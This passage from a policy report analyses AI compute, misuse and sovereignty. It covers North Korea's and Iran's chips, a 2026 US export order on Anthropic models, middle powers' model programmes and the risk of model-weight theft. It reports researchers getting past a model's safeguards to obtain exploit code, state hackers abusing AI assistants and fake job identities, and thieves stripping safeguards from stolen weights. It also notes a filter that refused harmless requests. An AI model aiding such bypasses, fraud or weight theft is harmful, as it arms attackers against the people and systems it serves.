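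Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) reports that Kim also called sanctions a major barrier to exchanges. This admission is one of the more credible official statements.

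State media claims are weaker evidence. *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the state news agency announced the test of a torpedo with AI technology but released no images. *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026) describes a tour where Kim called for AI in munitions production. These reports show what the leadership wants. Even if the torpedo works as advertised, a guidance system can run on one small chip, so building one has little to do with training a large model.

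The best public evidence on North Korea's hardware comes from INSS, a South Korean state think tank. ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) relays its finding that North Korea uses Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a data-centre chip from 2016), the GeForce RTX 2070 (a gaming card from 2018) and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 (a phone processor) for AI development and military applications. INSS says the country gets controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in China and elsewhere.

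An H100 is about 50 times as fast as a P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A thousand P100s would therefore do the work of about 20 H100s and need some 450 years for the example run. There is no public count of North Korea's P100s.

Old chips are good enough for many other purposes. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), INSS concluded from recent university papers that North Korea probably has working face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking. All four are useful for surveillance, and none needs a large cluster.

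University papers may understate what the army and intelligence services have. Daily NK's older report, *North Korea releases details about development of real-time license plate recognition technology*, found that Kim Il Sung University was using gaming cards from 2014 and that other researchers were apparently training models on ordinary processors because they lacked graphics cards. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (January 2026) reported large imports of better equipment, but relied on one unnamed source.

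Such reports have also become harder to check. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked North Korea's sanctions evasion. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement without Russia or China.

### What could the stolen cryptocurrency buy?

North Korea's hackers have stolen enough to pay for a one-model programme several times over, at least on paper. The table shows how many chips the estimated thefts could buy at the smugglers' prices used earlier, roughly $27,000 to $36,000 per H100-equivalent. The 2024 figure comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The 2025 figure is an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis, reported in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). The other figures come from TRM Labs'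 *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

| Period | Source | Estimated theft | H100-equivalents at smugglers' prices | Share of a $38bn gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | at least $1.19bn | 33,000–44,000 | 3% |
| 2025 | Payment Expert | at least $2.02bn | 56,000–75,000 | 5% |
| 2026 so far | TRM Labs | $7.4bn | 206,000–274,000 | 19% |
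| 2017–2026 | TRM Labs | $12.8bn | 356,000–474,000 | 34% |

The estimates agree fairly well. Chainalysis puts the total through 2025 at $6.75 billion, while TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion. The American government also says the 2025 total exceeded $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 figure, which includes a theft from the exchange Binance, equals about a quarter of North Korea's annual economic output.

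North Korea can't spend all of this. Exchanges and investigators freeze some of the stolen money, and brokers take a share for converting the rest into cash. The monitoring team found that North Korea relied heavily on Chinese traders for this and had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. North Korea also puts missiles and nuclear weapons first when it spends the proceeds.

Even with clean money, North Korea would struggle to find the chips. Its officials already use cryptocurrency to trade military equipment and copper, so payment is not the main problem. But if Chinese resellers filled orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, buying 40,000 would take between 133 and 200 orders, and each would have to go unnoticed. Chips bought with the entire 2026 haul would also need around a tenth of the electricity the country generates, or more if they were older models.

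Skilled staff would be even harder to get. A former North Korean programmer quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* named international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware as the main challenges. Even the few people with phones or computers can use only a censored intranet (Yeung 2026, *How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers*). The state gives selected programmers much better access, and the monitoring team thinks its cyber force is approaching China's and Russia's in sophistication. However, hacking does not teach people how to keep 33,000 chips working together for 100 days.

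North Korea built nuclear weapons under sanctions, so it would be unwise to rule out a determined AI effort. But North Korea could take decades to build those weapons because the design of a basic nuclear weapon has hardly changed since the 1940s. A frontier AI programme that took decades would be useless because the frontier would have moved on.

### Using other people's models

The clearest evidence of how North Korean hackers use AI comes from a server that one group used to control its attacks. Genians, a South Korean security company, spent months examining the server's logs and attributes the attacks to Kimsuky, a group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The group had installed three programs for running open-weight models on its own machines, which keeps its questions hidden from AI companies. It had set up one program to search a collection of documents and answer questions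 about it. It had also saved speech-transcription software and Korean-language tutorials on AI.

Genians found no large training datasets and no newly trained or fine-tuned models. It concluded that the group was still learning to build existing models into its attacks. One server can't show what every North Korean laboratory is doing, but it provides direct evidence of use, which most claims about the country lack.

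Neither state would need many chips to go further. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits in the memory of 35 H100s, so it could run on five eight-chip servers, which would cost somewhat over a million dollars at smugglers' prices. One batch of 200 to 300 chips could run five to eight copies. On P100s, K3 would need 175 chips and would run very slowly. Adapting a smaller model, as Iranian universities already do, takes only a few cards.

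Both states can use false accounts to access better models without chips of their own. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the state-backed hackers it had identified. OpenAI said in October 2024 that a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had asked ChatGPT for default passwords to industrial control equipment, but judged that the answers added little to what the group could have found elsewhere.

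North Korea also uses these models to earn money. It places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of them appeared unable to do the work without Claude. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one worker who pasted live subtitles from a job interview into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies, all hiring for AI development, showed interest in the same worker that day. The account comes from one investigator's unpublished notes, but it suggests how North Koreans could get jobs at AI companies. 38 North adds that some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. It also says that military intelligence is reportedly setting up an AI research unit, Research Center 227, near the universities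 that train these workers.

Some hackers use AI tools that their victims have already paid for. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google found that a suspected North Korean group had abused AI coding assistants in several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

Iran or North Korea could also rent chips under a false identity. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* repeats a 38 North warning that North Korea could get around its hardware shortage by leasing cloud capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for 33 days would cost about $1.6 million, which is enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. There is no public evidence that either state has tried this on such a scale.

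### Rival developers or misusers?

Iran and North Korea are now misusers of AI, meaning that they do harm with models that somebody else trained. While the leading developers keep building, they will probably remain misusers rather than become rival developers, which train their own models and might overtake a joint project.

Iran and North Korea could become rivals of a sort under an agreement with Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run. Either state might break that limit with rented or smuggled chips, but the resulting model would almost certainly be worse than those anyone can already download. If better methods kept cutting the required compute by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs in just over four years. Progress would probably be slower under such an agreement, since most of the people who now look for better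 methods would have stopped. Inspectors would still have to monitor cloud companies' customers as well as chip shipments.

Misuse is the more urgent problem, particularly by North Korea, whose hackers have already turned access into billions of dollars. Tracking where chips go would do little to stop them, because they need only an account, a few servers or a way into someone else's computer. A joint project would have to check the identities of customers and remote employees, maintain safeguards on the models it sells, and protect its weights from the same hackers. It would also need some agreement on publishing weights, since anyone who wants to misuse an open model can run it without permission.

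## What have India and other middle powers built?

India and several richer countries have trained large language models from scratch, but none of them is known to have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The largest Indian run with public details used less than 1% of that much compute. South Korea, Japan and France are richer per person and can buy chips as freely as India can, but they have also stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

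### Why these states want their own models

Governments usually call this goal sovereign AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts their motives into national interest, control over technology and soft power. Many want models that work well in languages foreign developers neglect, and many want to keep sensitive data at home. Putting an American company's servers in Delhi or Paris only partly solves the data problem, because the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets courts order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, also describes economic aims. Vietnam, for example, wants to be among South-East Asia's top four countries for AI research and applications by 2030.

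A state can do most of this with a model well behind the frontier. The fear of losing access to foreign models, as happened for 18 days in June 2026, is a better reason to build a more capable model.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, so Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

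On the evening of 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern. Woodward and Rogoyski identify the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which officials can use to tell one company it needs an export licence without writing a general rule.

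Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that the June order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. The June order went further in one respect by restricting foreigners' use of a model running on American servers. Remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

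The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim about Kimi by running that model.

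The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

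Mythos 5 returned only to a short list of users chosen by Anthropic, which was expanding the list in coordination with the American government. Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) says that Washington kept its restrictions on the model and that only the original Glasswing participants could use it, but Lutnick's letter had lifted the licence requirement for both models. An Indian bank outside Anthropic's list still could not use the best tool for finding flaws in its software.

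### How other governments reacted

G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case it did, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the leaders that the G7 should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Silicon Canals reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies must have unfettered access to top models to protect their infrastructure, and that the leaders discussed a scheme for trusted partners.

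The order also stopped the South Korean government and Korean companies from taking part in Project Glasswing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that such controls could return at any time. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) adds that Ha wanted to review whether the country's own model project could still narrow the gap with the frontier.

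India's government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the national AI strategy, according to The Free Press Journal. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) presents the government's support for twelve developers as a response to the ban, but Outlook Business reports that the government had chosen them earlier in the year. The ban gave Indian officials a better argument for a programme that was already two years old.

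### India's programme

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, about $1.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates. Some 44% of this is for computing. Indian data centre companies, rather than the government, own most of the chips. The mission pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users, who get an hour on a chip for an average of about 65 rupees (70 US cents).

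By early 2026 the scheme covered about 38,000 chips, and the government planned to add 20,000. Of the first 18,693, just over three-quarters were H100s or H200s, which have the same peak speed. If the later batches were similar, India has about 29,000 H100-equivalents in the scheme, not counting the slower chips. Together they would need almost four months to complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP. The chips are scattered across many sites and shared among start-ups, universities and government bodies, so the run would be possible only if the government took them away from nearly everyone else.

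Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, has made the most progress. In May 2025 it released a model built on one of Mistral's, and critics asked what was Indian about it. Nine months later, at an AI summit in Delhi, it presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for GigaChat 4, the training compute was:

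6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a seventh of GigaChat 4's total and falls below the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose. Chips were not the main constraint. The government had allotted Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. At 35% utilisation, that is enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or thirty times what the larger model's main training run used. Sarvam also needed compute for the smaller model, experiments and reinforcement learning, and it may not have had all the chips for the whole period. Even so, a more experienced team would probably have attempted a bigger model.

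The results were respectable for such a small training run. Sarvam reported 45% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and almost 79% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. American models had passed that SWE-bench score in October 2024 and that GPQA score in January 2025, so Sarvam was 13 to 16 months behind on these tests. The true lag was probably longer, as with Sber's results.

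BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has received almost 10 billion rupees from the mission, more than any other model project. The model it showed in Delhi, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. BharatGen says it will eventually build one with a trillion parameters.

Indian models attract little private money by frontier standards. Outlook Business cites a report that HCLTech, an Indian IT company, would invest $150 million in Sarvam as part of a $300 million funding round. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

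Data centres attract far more money, much of it from abroad. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion for a site in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft $17.5 billion for cloud and AI across India, and Amazon $35 billion for all its Indian businesses by 2030. India would have little claim on the chips in these companies' buildings if it fell out with Washington. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, have announced larger investments of about $100 billion each over seven to ten years, but they plan to rent much of the space to American companies.

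A cluster announced by the Indian company Yotta may matter more for an Indian frontier model. In February 2026 Yotta said it would spend $2 billion on 20,736 of Nvidia's B300 chips and open the site in August. The chips would equal about 50,000 H100s, which is enough to finish the example run in just over two months and within the range for a one-model programme. If the government paid Yotta to turn away its other customers, India would have enough Indian-owned hardware to train a model at California's threshold.

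### Indonesia and Brazil

Most other large nonaligned countries adapt foreign models. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, from the technology companies GoTo and Indosat, is a well-documented example. The developers built its first versions by further training Google and Meta models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens of mostly Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and English text. This further training takes around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the compute for Sarvam's run.

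Brazil has a bigger budget, with a national AI plan worth 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years. But consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that Brazil's SoberanIA model was closed at launch, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Both countries also now need American licences for advanced chips, but India does not.

### How near have richer countries come?

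South Korea, Japan and France are a useful test of what India could achieve with more money and experience. All three are American allies and can import advanced chips without a licence.

South Korea runs its programme as a contest. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch and began eliminating the weakest. It dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, in January 2026 after finding that part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

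CNAS gives unusually full details of one entry, SK Telecom's A.X K1. The model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for about 73 days, so it got 10% to 15% of the chips' theoretical 8-bit speed, compared with about 17% for DeepSeek's V3 a year earlier. SK Telecom's engineers evidently know how to run a cluster of this size, though it was small by frontier standards.

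LG's K-EXAONE did best in the first round. It scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified and 79% on GPQA Diamond, which put it 11 to 14 months behind American models when it came out around the end of 2025. South Korea should soon have far more hardware, since Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply its government and largest companies with more than 260,000 chips.

Japan has spent more on infrastructure than on models. Its National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion tokens, also about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute released the model in December 2024 and claimed that it beat GPT-3.5, which was then two years old. In March 2026 the online retailer Rakuten released a model of about 700 billion parameters with government support, and users soon noticed that DeepSeek V3 was named in its configuration file. The Japanese government has since planned to spend about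 1 trillion yen ($6 to $7 billion) over five years on a new domestic effort involving SoftBank. That is the largest public commitment to a single model programme in any of these countries, but it would cover about seven weeks of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026.

France has come closest, through the private company Mistral. Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In Sber's November comparison, Mistral 4 Large scored about the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had in February. That suggests Mistral was at most nine months behind, though this is only one test. In 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million for a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300s, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents. It could now train a model at California's threshold in a little over three months, if it could spare the whole site.

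The table compares these programmes. Each lag is the time from when an American model reached a similar score to when the national model was released. For France, the lag ends at the date of Sber's comparison instead. Companies may have done larger training runs without publishing the details.

| Country | Known chips | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Best model with comparable results | Estimated lag | Foreign dependence |
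|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 38,000 in the public scheme; 20,736 B300s announced | 7 × 10^23 | Sarvam 105B | 13–16 months | American chips; American companies own many large sites |
| Indonesia | no public count | 3 × 10^21, on top of a foreign model | Sahabat-AI | not measured | Google and Meta models; American chips under licence |
| South Korea | up to 1,536 H200s for A.X K1; over 260,000 Nvidia chips promised | 2 × 10^24 | K-EXAONE | 11–14 months | American chips, though with Korean memory |
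| Japan | over 10,000 at SoftBank; 6,128 H200s in a public supercomputer | 2 × 10^24 | LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | about 2 years | American chips; some Chinese base models |
| France | 13,800 GB300s at Mistral | 2 × 10^25 | Mistral 4 Large | up to 9 months, on one test | American chips; foreign investors |

Russia trained GigaChat 4 under sanctions with more compute than any known run in India, South Korea or Japan, so unrestricted access to chips has clearly not been enough. These countries could have bought the 33,000 H100s for the example run at any time since 2024, but no company there expected to earn the money back and no government was willing to pay for it. One of the middle powers will quite likely pass 10^26 FLOP in the next year or two, as clusters like Mistral's and Yotta's open, but by then the leaders will be training with more compute than that.

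### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index includes only projects with government backing and substantial public money. An early version listed about 40 projects in 2024, according to Lawfare, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the total at 184 in 67 countries as of August 2026. India has eleven, more than any other country. Disclosed investment is much more concentrated than the projects, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for almost two-thirds of it, although these totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

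When CNAS first published the index in April 2026, about 70% of the infrastructure and model projects had a foreign partner. The share had fallen to 63% by August, because about half of the projects added since January named no foreign partner. The lower share may exaggerate the projects' independence, since a government that buys Nvidia chips through a local dealer may not list Nvidia as a partner. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any public computing project outside China that could run without American technology.

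Countries have become more independent in models than in hardware. About 40% of the model projects now train from scratch, and their number has roughly doubled each year. CNAS says all of them "lag far behind the frontier", and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

The rest adapt other developers' open-weight models, most often Meta's Llama, and the supply of such models has become less secure. The newsletter consensusdrift, written by one of the index's compilers, notes that Meta judged its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release and that Alibaba has hinted it may also move away from open releases. Woodward and Rogoyski add that, according to July reports, the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

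### Build, keep a fallback or bargain?

Supporters of building at the frontier compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though they had been allies for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski think the parallel is close. But Galileo had a fixed target, which was to locate a phone to within a few metres, while a country that matched Fable 5 would need a better model a few months later to keep up.

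Building its own model also doesn't free a state from American export controls, because the model needs American chips. Chips that the state already owns do keep working after deliveries stop, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. But a state can get most of this extra security by buying chips and running someone else's open-weight model on them.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run capable open or licensed models as a fallback for its most important services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt a model to its own languages for single-digit millions. They advise states to store the weights rather than rely on downloading them later. The June episode suggests that a fallback would often be good enough, since users who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 appeared a month later. Weaker models can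 also do useful work that a government would not entrust to a foreign company. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and found that it translated them better than one of Meta's models.

Open models are least useful as a fallback in cybersecurity, where they are furthest behind. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a trailing capability as a minimum and warn that attackers may have something better. The need for a fallback alone also makes training from scratch hard to justify when free Chinese models are stronger. The best argument for Sarvam or K-EXAONE is that the free releases may stop, and a country that has never trained a large model would then need years to learn how.

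Other analysts favour bargaining for access. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which states reduce their risks through alliances and partnerships. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht as arguing that the reflex to seek sovereignty leaves these countries on a "permanent periphery". Some middle powers have a lot to bargain with. South Korea makes most of the memory that Nvidia depends on, and Japan makes many of the materials and machines that chip factories use. India can mainly offer a huge market. Tata Consultancy Services alone plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

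But on 12 June the American government overrode the commercial interests of a leading American company without warning its allies, so a promise of access depends on the current administration's willingness to keep it. A state with a working fallback can bargain better because it can refuse bad terms. For most middle powers, it makes sense to combine access with a fallback and leave frontier development to others.

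India is the hardest case because it could afford to try. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion. That is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, but less than 1% of the central government's annual spending. The fund would comfortably pay for a one-model programme at California's threshold. India would need five times as much to match what OpenAI probably spends on research and training in 2026.

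## Could stolen model weights replace a home-grown programme?

A state that stole the weights of a frontier model could use the model without doing any of the research behind it. Russia could run one for its intelligence services on chips it already has. But Russian engineers would not learn from the weights how to build the next model, and within about four to seven months they could probably download an open-weight model that was as good in most respects.

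### What would a thief have?

A model's weights are a file, or a set of files, whose size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 865 to 893 gigabytes, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so its weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. American developers keep the size of their models secret, but outside guesses for the largest go up to about 10 trillion parameters, which would take up 5 to 10 terabytes.

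Anyone with the stolen weights and enough chips can run the model, train it further or use it to teach smaller models, and the developer can't switch it off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. That version could be more useful than the original for some work, because safeguards can get in the way. Moonshot AI's official description of its model, *Kimi K3*, reports that Claude Fable 5 hit safety fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in one test of very long software projects.

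The thief would not have the training data, the training code, the records of failed experiments or the staff who remember why those experiments failed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so it can't be isolated in one file. Someone who downloads K3 also gets Moonshot's technical report, so they may learn more about how the model was made than a thief would learn about a closed model.

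DeepSeek's releases suggest how much difference the missing training methods can make. The preview of V4 Pro scored 12.8% on DeepSWE, the test of long software projects. The official version, released in August 2026, has the same basic structure but scored 62.7%, presumably because DeepSeek had trained it further. If V4 Pro had been a closed model, someone who stole the preview's weights would have needed DeepSeek's later training methods, or equally good ones, to get the same improvement.

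### How many chips does a stolen model need?

Even for one user, the chips have to hold the whole model. vLLM's guide describes running V4 Pro on one server with eight Nvidia H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory. At the smugglers' prices used earlier, that would cost between $220,000 and $290,000.

The type of chip matters a great deal when serving larger numbers of users. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of AI agents fixing software and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. For V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 system and 1.4 on the H200.

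That fortyfold gap probably overstates the difference between the chips. A GB300 has about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H200 and seven to eight times its peak speed when each chip uses its fastest suitable number format. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) says NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and thinks that one may have more room for improvement. If good engineers could narrow the gap to eightfold, an H200 would serve about seven agents.

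The table uses both assumptions. Its national programme runs 100,000 agents at once. Meta's employees each use roughly a million output tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At 20 to 30 tokens a second, 100,000 agents would produce as many tokens a day as 170,000 to 260,000 of those employees use.

| Use of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model | GB300-class chips | H200s, if well tuned | H200s, as measured |
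|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 agents | 18 | 140 | 710 |
| National programme (100,000 agents) | 1,700 | 14,000 | 71,000 |

Epoch AI's model of inference gives a similar result for the newest chips. It implies that each chip can produce about 1,800 output tokens a second when running a trillion-parameter model with fairly long prompts, which is enough for 60 to 90 agents.

A bigger model needs more chips. Moonshot recommends serving K3 on groups of at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, although far fewer could hold the model. If the number of chips rises in proportion to parameters, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about six times as many chips as the table shows.

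Russia's estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents could run 2,000 to 48,000 agents on a stolen model of that size. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, because H100s have less memory than H200s. Iran could run 200 to 1,200 agents on an assumed 1,000 H100s. A thousand of North Korea's old P100s could run at most two dozen.

A few hundred agents would be enough for a serious hacking campaign. Running 1,000 on V4 Pro would take about 1.4 megawatts even at the measured H200 rate, and North Korea could easily supply that much power. But none of the three states is known to have enough chips to run a stolen model of the largest size for its whole government, let alone its economy.

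### How well do developers protect their weights?

Most discussion of this question uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

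| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Russia's intelligence services belong in the last two rows, and North Korea's hackers may be nearly as capable. A developer at SL3 therefore can't count on keeping either out.

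A speaker notes in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, that developers do not publish their security levels. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said the new measures did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published that month, judged that security at AI projects fell far short of what could keep out states.

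Later assessments are only a little more encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, and others had made no public security commitment. It warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, and that securing their hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise applies only once the developer sees evidence that its models are good at certain dangerous tasks, and it sets no measurable standard.

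Work on SL5, the highest level, has at least begun. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements that data centres could follow, though its publication doesn't mean that any developer meets them. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists two groups developing SL5, one working on a standard that companies could adopt and the other on highly secure computing clusters.

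Governments outside the United States might not welcome every improvement in security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether tight security could do harm by hiding one country's AI work from others. A joint project would need weights that are hard to steal and inspectors who can still see what its members are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping the weights at a few known sites, where inspectors could monitor everything a model is used for. A single stolen copy would defeat that plan because inspectors could not monitor its use.

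### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions no theft of weights.

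Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. A year later, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well companies protect weights that never leave their own systems.

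The evidence of stolen know-how is stronger. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. RAND thinks such knowledge is much harder to contain than weights, because a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that model weights are safe. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft or might not want to disclose it.

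### How quickly would a stolen copy lose value?

GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scored 162.5. The frontier therefore rose by roughly 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year.

The value of a stolen model to an outsider depends on how much better it is than one the outsider could download legally. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January, with an average gap of 8 points. At 1.25 points a month, closing that gap would take more than six months. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months.

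| Age of stolen copy | Points behind the frontier | Compared with the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 8 ahead |
| 3 months | 4 | 4 ahead |
| 6 months | 7.5 | about equal |
| 12 months | 15 | 7 behind |

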